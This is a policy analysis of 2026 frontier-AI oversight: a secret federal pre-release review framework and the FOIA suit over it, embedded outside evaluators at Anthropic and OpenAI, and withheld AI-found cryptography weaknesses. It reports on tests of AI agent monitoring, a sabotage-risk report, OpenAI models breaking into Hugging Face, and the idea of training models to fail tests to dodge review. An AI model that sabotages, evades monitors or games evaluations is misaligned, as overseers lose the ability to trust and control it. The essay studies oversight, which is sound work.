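President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. According to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), the administration had abruptly pulled a previous version a few weeks earlier, when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing.

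The order gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and to set up a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model before release, and selected "trusted partners" would also get the model early. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points to a clause under which the order does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting."

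The review soon looked less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the bureau relied on a power it had never before used to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 first returned only for trusted partners, and the bureau lifted all the controls on June 30. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI agreed around the same time to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted.

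That month, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the program was really a licensing system that developers could not refuse. The order does rule out licensing, and the controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, but a developer that watched Anthropic's models go offline has a strong reason to volunteer. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a person familiar with the discussions said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces."

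An agency can usually adopt a voluntary arrangement without the public comment that a binding rule normally requires.

### What is known about the framework

On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to describe its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already given feedback on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with these three and other leading companies, including Meta and Nvidia.

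Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who heard about those meetings. They told Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer would restrict its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

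These accounts are plausible, but nobody can check them against the text. They also leave out what happens if officials decide that a model is dangerous, which is the most important point. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear by mid-October which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

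### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the export-control bureau. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the program. It also asks for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse that helps companies find and fix software flaws, and for an index of anything the agencies withhold. It does not ask for the classified tests or thresholds.

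ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked the court to order the records released by September 30. It argued that the information would quickly become outdated, because officials might apply the secret rules again whenever a company released a new model.

In mid-September, the science office made its first release, 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two senior officials who had taken part in the discussions. In a court filing on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms GOLD EAGLE gave to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs.

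The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but ONCD then declined to produce key documents. ONCD sent the refusal on October 30, on behalf of all four agencies. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which describes the letter and its index, reports that ONCD withheld all 30 records, or 60 pages, in full.

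| What ONCD withheld | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

No court appears to have ruled on these claims as of early December 2026.

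### How strong the government's claims are

Exemption 1, for classified information, is probably the government's best argument for withholding the framework. ONCD wrote that releasing the information could cause "grave damage to national security," and judges usually defer to officials on such questions. But the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken loosely, or the government may have classified the document later. Officials can classify a record after someone has requested it, but only under stricter conditions. A judge could resolve much of this by reading the seven pages in private.

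For Exemption 3, ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. The Act could cover details of a software flaw, but it seems less suited to the government's own description of how its review works.

Exemption 5 strongly protects the draft executive order, which is both a draft and a record of legal advice. But the White House called the framework complete, and the protection for internal deliberations generally does not cover a policy the government has adopted. The separate protection for the President's communications can still cover finished documents. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, warning that the government was claiming a power to govern by "secret law." Protect Democracy could make a similar argument, but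 it would also have to defeat the claim that the framework is classified.

ONCD withheld the trusted partners' names under Exemption 4 because it had derived them from confidential customer lists received for national security purposes. Companies usually keep customer lists private, so this claim has some merit after *Argus Leader*. But it would not justify withholding the standards officials used to choose among the customers.

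ONCD also said that it could not reasonably separate any part of the records for release. This is hard to believe if, as Axios's sources said, the framework contains a statement that it does not restrict open models once developers have released them. Publishing that statement seems unlikely to endanger national security.

Even if the government wins, the index has already confirmed that what looks like a finished framework existed by the deadline. It also suggests that officials chose trusted partners from customer lists submitted by companies, and told developers which customers could have early access. The first message about this dates from June 25, five weeks before the framework, so officials were deciding who got early access before they had finished the rules.

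The index also raises doubts about the program's legal basis, because the only record ONCD identified on that subject is a draft from before the President signed the order. In the Hawaii case, the Navy would not even confirm that there was a project, so the public had no list of documents to examine.

The secrecy could easily outlast its usefulness, because classification often lasts ten years. By then the models would be obsolete, and the public would have had no chance to influence how officials reviewed them.

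### Secret results, methods and criteria

Reviewing a model involves three kinds of information that the government might want to keep secret. Suppose officials test whether a model can break into 20 simulated computer networks.

| | Example | What outsiders could dispute if they knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Results | The model broke into 7 networks | Whether the developer has described the model's abilities honestly |
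| Methods | The design of each network and the flaws in it | Whether the test is realistic |
| Criteria | A model that breaks into 5 or more goes only to trusted partners at first | Whether 5 is the right limit, and whether officials apply it equally |

Officials have a strong case for withholding detailed results that would help an attacker. Reporting that a model found a way into a common type of network could help hackers find the flaw before anyone fixes it. Results can also reveal an unreleased product to competitors, and developers that expected publication might share less or leave the voluntary program. Still, officials could release a general conclusion, or publish more after developers repair the flaws.

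There are also good reasons to keep the detailed methods secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them and so avoid a review. Tests of hacking skill might also reveal which weaknesses American intelligence agencies know about. The second risk is serious because the order put a group led by the National Security Agency in charge of developing the framework (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*).

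If the testing methods are secret, outside experts cannot tell whether they miss something important. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Protect Democracy pointed out that independent researchers could not know whether the government's review would catch similar behavior. Jake Taylor, the founding director of the Commerce Department's AI testing center, argued in August for public, standardized testing tools. According to Protect Democracy, he thought the benefits of trusted, independent standards outweighed the risks of disclosure. One compromise would be to publish the types of attack a test covers but not its questions.

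The government has weaker but real reasons for hiding its criteria. If it published a threshold, foreign governments would learn what level of hacking ability worries the United States, and a developer might aim to stay just below that level. Officials may also want to change the rules quickly as models improve. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and said the document is still evolving. Publishing the names of trusted partners could also show hackers which companies to break into for early access to a powerful model.

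Officials could separate much of the information that is safe to publish from what must stay secret. Publishing a limit of 5 out of 20 would reveal little if the 20 tests stayed secret. California already requires large developers to describe their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so publishing a general description of the government's thresholds would not be a radical step. Officials could publish the standards for becoming a trusted partner without naming any partners. If the framework changes often, they could put a date and version number on it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but "no good reason to hide how the program works."

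### What secret criteria prevent

Without the criteria, outsiders can say that a particular model seems too dangerous to release, but they cannot argue that the government's limit is too high or ignores an important kind of harm. In a statement supporting the lawsuit, California state senator Josh Becker said that his legislature was considering its own AI standards but could not make them consistent with federal rules it was not allowed to read.

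Arthur Rothrock's company, Legion LegalTech, builds legal software on frontier models and lost access to two of them in June. He said about 100 organizations reportedly receive models early, but he cannot find out whether his competitors are among them or how to apply. Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that test AI systems, said investors can allow for the cost of burdensome rules but not of unknown ones. Both men have a commercial interest in the outcome, but their complaints are reasonable. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favors the big companies that have read the framework.

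Secret criteria also make favoritism hard to detect. In the example, suppose officials restrict one company's model for breaking into 7 networks but let a rival release a model that broke into 8. If the limit of 5 were public, an inspector with access to both results could report that officials had broken their own rule, without revealing either score. If the limit were secret, the restricted company might not know anything was wrong, and officials could later say they had considered other factors.

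Publishing the criteria would not be enough, because someone would still have to compare them with the secret results. If the criteria are as vague as Axios's sources suggest, publishing them would not help much, but people could at least object to the vagueness. Protect Democracy argues that the public could not tell if officials had favored anyone, though it has not shown that they did. This worries groups on both the left and right, and in September more than two dozen of them asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

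Three developers got something like a comment stage, since they saw a draft and could suggest changes before the government finished it. Consulting them was sensible because they know a great deal about frontier models, but they also had an interest in light requirements and in rules that suited large companies. Smaller developers, independent security experts and the people whose computers a model might attack had no similar chance to object.

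## Outside evaluators inside AI companies, and who decides what they publish

In 2026, while the US government kept its review framework secret, Anthropic and OpenAI began a separate experiment with restricted-access review. Outside evaluators work in the companies' offices, examine confidential material and report publicly.

Most outside testing gives evaluators much less information. They usually query a model over the internet before its release, and Charnock and colleagues complained in January 2026 that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. In September 2026, Charnock, Williams and colleagues set out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* how on-site reviews could work. They argue that such reviews can examine risks that depend on how a company uses its models internally, which a remote test would probably miss.

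### Reading the unredacted report

The on-site reviews grew out of an earlier practice in which an evaluator read a company's full report and told the public what it thought. The evaluator was usually METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, meaning actions the models might take on their own that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the public version fairly represented the full one. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and praised the company's openness about its redactions.

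After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions from that work in an online discussion: wording from an "assurance checklist," some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that none of them had affected METR's conclusions. Readers learned far more from this list than they would have from a label like "removed for public safety," and it revealed almost nothing secret.

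By November 2026, METR had published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them. The last two covered a report from August and came out on October 20 and November 5. In the meantime, METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Reviews this slow can improve the next report, but they come too late to influence decisions about the current model.

For a broader METR project, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, how they used AI internally and how they monitored it. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish its report. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that the public version left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

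METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. According to a reader's comment on the report, a footnote adds that the companies could silently leave the project at any time, that METR set a "relatively high bar" for objecting to a redaction, and that it avoided some unflattering claims to protect its working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer standards for what companies disclose to an evaluator and to the public.

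These compromises may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but they make it hard for a reader to learn from this report which company was the most careful.

### The first evaluators on site

METR carried out the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. It carried out the second at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

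| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One person from METR | Staff from METR and Redwood Research |
| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days |
| Subject | Part of the system that monitors AI agents inside the company | How the models behaved during the Hugging Face incident |
| What the public got | A report, with sensitive details redacted | A report covering the methods, evidence, limits on access and significance of the redactions |

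Both assessments were narrow. At OpenAI, the evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The plan was for two days on site, but when early versions of the report showed gaps, the evaluators asked for more access and OpenAI agreed to two further visits.

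OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, except for a description of the review's scope and terms that it had agreed on with the evaluators. California's SB 53 is stricter as written, because it lets a developer redact its own report only for reasons listed in the law. However, the evaluators could tell readers how much the redactions mattered, which SB 53 does not require anyone to do.

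METR reported finding several previously unknown vulnerabilities at Anthropic, and the company fixed one serious problem within 24 hours. But METR's public report describes no formal procedure for cases where Anthropic refuses to fix a problem. In October, METR published the results of a third exercise, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring.

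The pilots gave the public some independent findings about internal use of AI. In California, developers' own assessments of that use go only to a state office. The pilots also show that a company can let a critic examine sensitive systems and then publish something. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted the same kind of risk, that of leaks, that the NRC cited when it refused a closed hearing at Diablo Canyon, but the two companies chose the critics themselves.

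### The dispute over what evaluators can publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, rather than just short visits (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit."

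Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control." As Charnock and colleagues describe his proposal, a company could still redact four kinds of information:

- details that would weaken security
- legally privileged material
- commercially sensitive information
- information that a third party had given in confidence

It could not redact a finding just for being unfavorable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators access like that of employees, and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence."

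Amodei's exception for commercially sensitive information could conflict with his ban on redacting findings because they are unfavorable. A finding that a product's safeguards are weak is unfavorable, and it is also commercially sensitive because customers may leave. If the company alone decided which test applied, it would keep much of the editorial control he wanted it to give up.

However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13 that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people who knew about the talks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

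Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. While new firms were learning how its models worked, it kept a right to review and approve their reports. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

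On October 15 Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish. For METR, Anthropic seems to have largely kept Amodei's promise. A new evaluator is in a weaker position because its reports need Anthropic's approval. Anthropic's reason for this has some merit, because a newcomer could misread a result, but the company could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft instead of holding a veto.

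### Why both sides care

The companies mainly fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. An evaluator who works in an office for months overhears conversations and learns how engineers solve problems, even without copying a file. According to Reuters, the two sides have discussed letting company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

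Some secrets could also help attackers, which is one reason Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives for not publishing everything. Attackers can target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Working on site reduces this danger because evaluators can use the company's computers and leave the material there.

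Another worry is that an evaluator's frank notes could become evidence against the AI company in a lawsuit. A US court once made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree to warn the company of such demands, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

Evaluators want control over what they publish because their reports are of little use if readers suspect that the company wrote them. They also need to publish facts that a company may consider secret. A person who knew about past dealings told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, an evaluator might think a model is risky because of how the company trained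 it, but competitors would like to know that training method.

The companies' concerns justify careful rules about what evaluators can take away and whom they can work for next. They are a much weaker reason to let companies control evaluators' conclusions, because an evaluator can say that a company's monitoring is inadequate without revealing how it works.

### A proposal for quarterly reports

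Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public reporting. In all of them, the company would see the full findings.

| Level | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that a review took place | No public pressure to fix problems |
| A statement | The company, purpose and dates | Readers may assume the company passed |
| A summary report | Main findings, recommendations, and limits on access | Readers cannot judge the evidence |
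| A detailed report | The methods, evidence and reasoning as well | More work to prepare, and more risk of revealing secrets |

They recommend that evaluators who are continuously present write a detailed report at least every three months. The company would have a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for redactions. It could remove sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep control of the text and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

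Suppose evaluators stage 100 harmful actions by an AI agent, and the company's monitors catch 60. The evaluators conclude that the monitoring is inadequate, and the company redacts the number because it could encourage an attacker. The evaluators could write that they based their conclusion mainly on the redacted figure. Readers would know that the monitoring had failed a test and could ask when the company would fix it, but they could not argue that the staged actions were too easy to catch, or that 60 was a good score for such a hard test.

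This is a useful substitute for the power to restore a redacted passage, which the auditors in Illinois also lack. It does very little harm to a company whose redactions are honest. But the evaluators must be willing to say that a redaction was important, even if they hope the company will invite them back.

The paper also discusses an exit clause, which would let a company block a report and disclose only the review's purpose and dates. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but could badly distort the public record. If 5 of 20 assessments found serious problems and companies blocked 4 of those 5, 94% of the 16 published reports would be favorable, compared with 75% of all 20 assessments. Readers could at least see that four reports were missing and wonder what they found. Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies should guarantee they will not block publication.

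A company would also have to respond in public by saying which recommendations it planned to adopt and how, explaining why it was rejecting any important ones, and reporting on its progress. A senior employee would be responsible for the response. If that person did too little, the evaluators could go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the most serious cases, they might eventually send a largely unredacted report to the government, though according to the paper this would probably be difficult to arrange while the assessments are voluntary.

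The duty to respond resembles agencies' duty under the 1978 NEPA regulations, but the company would have to answer only the evaluators' recommendations. Someone who read the report and noticed a different problem would have no right to an answer. The proposal also doesn't tie reports to releases, so a company could launch a model two weeks after one report and two and a half months before the next.

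The main recommendations set no date for publishing redacted passages. Once a company had fixed a weakness, the evaluators could easily publish the redacted passage about it in their next quarterly report, unless the passage would still help someone attack other systems.

### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this raises doubts about independence. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes similar doubts and questions about whether the science of testing is good enough yet.

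Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a shared fund or the government, but neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is large enough that it can probably afford to lose Anthropic's fee, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators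 should avoid significant commercial ties to the companies they assess, which Accenture would have difficulty doing.

METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it should not need any one company's fee. But it still needs access that only the companies can provide. More donations would not remove that dependence, which seems to have influenced the four-company report.

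It could also help if evaluators disclosed their conflicts of interest, rotated between companies, and waited before taking a job with a company they had assessed or one of its competitors. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. But few people have the right expertise, so banning everyone with past connections to an AI company would leave hardly anyone to do the work.

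Supporters of embedded evaluation often compare it to bank supervision or to the NRC's practice of stationing at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. These programs show that on-site inspection is practical. But unlike embedded AI evaluators, bank and nuclear inspectors work for the government and have a legal right to enter, so a bank cannot replace its examiner with a friendlier one or end the inspections after a bad report.

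The companies have taken some steps toward making the practice general. Anthropic signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for a law on frontier AI. Such a law would be more convincing if a public body chose the evaluators and charged the companies for their work.

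### When companies withhold models from a government tester

Even government evaluators can be denied access. According to news reports in September 2026, AI companies had withheld models from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government. The institute relies on voluntary cooperation, and no British law requires companies to hand over a model before release.

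By December the institute had at least some early access. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* describes its tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute also published results from testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer could not have done. These tests do not show that every company now cooperates, or that cooperating companies would continue to do so after an embarrassing result.

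The EU's AI Office has legal powers to get access to models on the EU market, but these may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

A tester that depends on companies to grant access voluntarily could at least publish a list of the models it had asked to see and the companies that refused. The list would reveal that some unreleased products exist, so it might have to wait until they launch. The public could still tell a model that passed a government test from one that was never given it.

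### Questions the evaluators do not ask

Even an independent evaluator with full access answers only the questions in its agreement. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessments cover, at minimum, how a company monitors its AI agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models behave as intended. These priorities are sensible after the Hugging Face incident, but they leave out misuse by customers, effects on jobs, and whether the company should release the model at all. Charnock and colleagues want later assessments to cover more subjects, including the security of model weights.

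Unlike an impact statement, an embedded assessment does not have to consider alternatives. An evaluator might recommend a better monitor, but is less likely to ask whether the company could get most of the benefit from a weaker model. Experts can also miss things that outsiders notice, as the anthrax scenario in Boston showed.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks outside evaluators can be valuable but worries that the science can't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make structured safety claims that someone could check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that if the only evidence is private, the field has to rely on opaque judgment and can't develop standards.

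An accountant can reasonably say "we checked the books" because other accountants know roughly what that involves, but "we checked the model" means much less. Cotra's argument is therefore strong for evidence about how a company or evaluator reached a judgment, since other researchers need to see that evidence and it would seldom help an attacker. The argument is weaker for detailed descriptions of unfixed flaws.

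### Letting outsiders put questions through them

The embedded-assessment proposal does not appear to let the public ask the evaluators questions, but it could easily do so. Before each quarterly report, the evaluators could publish the subjects they plan to examine and invite questions for a few weeks. They would group similar questions, investigate the most useful ones, and explain in the report why they left out the rest.

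Suppose a hospital's security manager asks whether the company's agents could reach outside networks during testing. The evaluators might answer that they had checked and found the restrictions adequate, or that they had found a problem that the company was fixing. Neither answer reveals how the restrictions work. At Diablo Canyon, Mothers for Peace got a similar reply about fuel fires, but it came from the agency whose work the group was criticizing.

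This would take time from a small number of qualified people, and organized campaigns might send thousands of identical messages. Evaluators would not have to investigate each message separately, though, and a good question from outside could keep them from missing something important. They would need the right to pursue questions slightly outside the original agreement. Charnock and colleagues already recommend that a company grant requests for further information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell the evaluators.

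Outsiders might also be able to supply their own tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google never saw. Evaluators normally have to send their questions to the company in readable form, so the company could later train a model on them. In the pilot, approved code redactions, together with hardware that confirmed what was running, kept each side's secrets from the other. Google still controlled part of the system that the testers had to trust, and the pilot could not verify everything.

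A virologist could use this arrangement to submit a set of dangerous questions without publishing them or giving them to the developer. The evaluators would run the test and report the score, or say only whether the result had changed their conclusions. That would restore some of the fact-checking that public comment loses to secrecy, at least for outsiders who know enough to write a good test.

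## Capability findings too dangerous to publish, and proposals for graded disclosure

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps passwords, bank transfers and private messages secret, so a working attack could do enormous harm. The companies disclosed very little beyond the existence of the weaknesses.

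### What the companies disclosed

The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. The US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

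They did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to publish and when. They also restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

The public had first heard about the discoveries from officials on December 2, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had reported findings affecting cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies' assurance that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." But on the same day the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption.

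Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery a day later. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms currently in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and he declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Confirmation by a second government adds some support, but it was not fully independent because the British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

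### Four levels of detail

A company with a dangerous finding has more choices than publishing it or hiding it. It can reveal any of four levels of detail.

| Level | In the cryptography case | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That a finding exists | AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Ask who has checked it and what the companies will do |
| How serious it is | Which algorithms are weaker, and how soon people must replace them | Decide how fast to act, or dispute the deadline |
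| How the company reached it | The mathematical argument, and how the model found it | Check the finding, and perhaps repeat it |
| The working result | An attack that someone could run | Test their own systems, or break into other people's |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that the finding exists and partly described how serious it is. They did not name the algorithms, so a hospital cannot tell whether the weakness affects its records.

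The levels are harder to keep separate than the table suggests. The NSA's guidance told operators which encryption methods to remove, and within hours the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda was trying to infer the weakness behind it. His *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web's traffic, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." He also reasoned that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA had not mentioned a major advance in quantum computing. Officials have not confirmed either inference.

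If Valsorda is right, foreign intelligence agencies could have worked out the same thing, and withholding the names mainly kept them from ordinary users. If he is wrong, withholding them may have misled attackers. Either way, it is hard to tell people what to replace without revealing what is vulnerable.

### The cost of saying so little

Vague warnings left people unsure how worried to be. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed: "Yes, it's a big deal." Prince told people to assume the problem affected the two most common kinds of web encryption. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice. Anthropic and OpenAI chose a deadline in 2027, while Britain kept its existing target of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Both dates may be reasonable, since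 an AI company can probably replace its software faster than a power grid can, but outsiders can't judge.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) worries that organizations will now rush to upgrade, which costs more than a planned change and can take important systems offline. As he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He wants the government to brief more cryptographers and let them talk. This form of restricted-access review could have settled some of the confusion without revealing the attack.

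Anthropic handled a different discovery much more openly. On November 30 it published four papers about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. It had already shown the results to several members of an outside group that reviews cryptographic incidents, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026). Rumors still spread that no encryption was safe, but outside experts could read the papers and explain that they did not threaten cryptography in use. Without a briefing, nobody could do the same for the withheld findings.

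Who is told first also matters. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks other people's codes, so it can benefit from a weakness that stays secret. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions.

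Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. One of the unnamed sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the secret may last only months, while replacing the world's encryption will take years. A few months still help defenders, but only if they know what to fix.

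### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time, but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a paper and a small version of the model, then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

By August, two recent graduates of Brown University had built and released a model of the same size, using what OpenAI had published about its method. When OpenAI released the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People surveyed had also found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's.

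The immediate danger was therefore smaller than OpenAI had feared, although misuse of generated text is hard to detect. The delay gave researchers nine months to study the risks. But OpenAI had described its method, and withholding only the working result gave about six months of protection.

### A confidential panel for safety claims

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues propose a different approach, in which a company that keeps its evidence secret has to claim less. NeurIPS is one of the main AI research conferences, and the rule would apply to papers arguing, for example, that a frontier model is safe enough to release or that its safeguards are adequate. They point out that the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to check. A paper on image recognition usually comes with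 code and a fixed set of test images, while a company may report in a few sentences that its model cannot help build a weapon.

Authors would list each safety claim and assign it to one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors share | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication would not materially increase the risk | Everything needed to repeat the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
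| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but confidential review is possible | The evidence to approved reviewers, and a summary with reasons for redactions to everyone | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim, and the reasons nobody else can check it | Background only |

For the most hazardous controlled claims, a panel of five to seven people would read the evidence and state publicly whether it was adequate. The members would be independent academics or staff of government AI safety institutes. They would serve three-year terms and could not review work by anyone they had worked with in the previous five years. The conference would keep a record of who opened the files.

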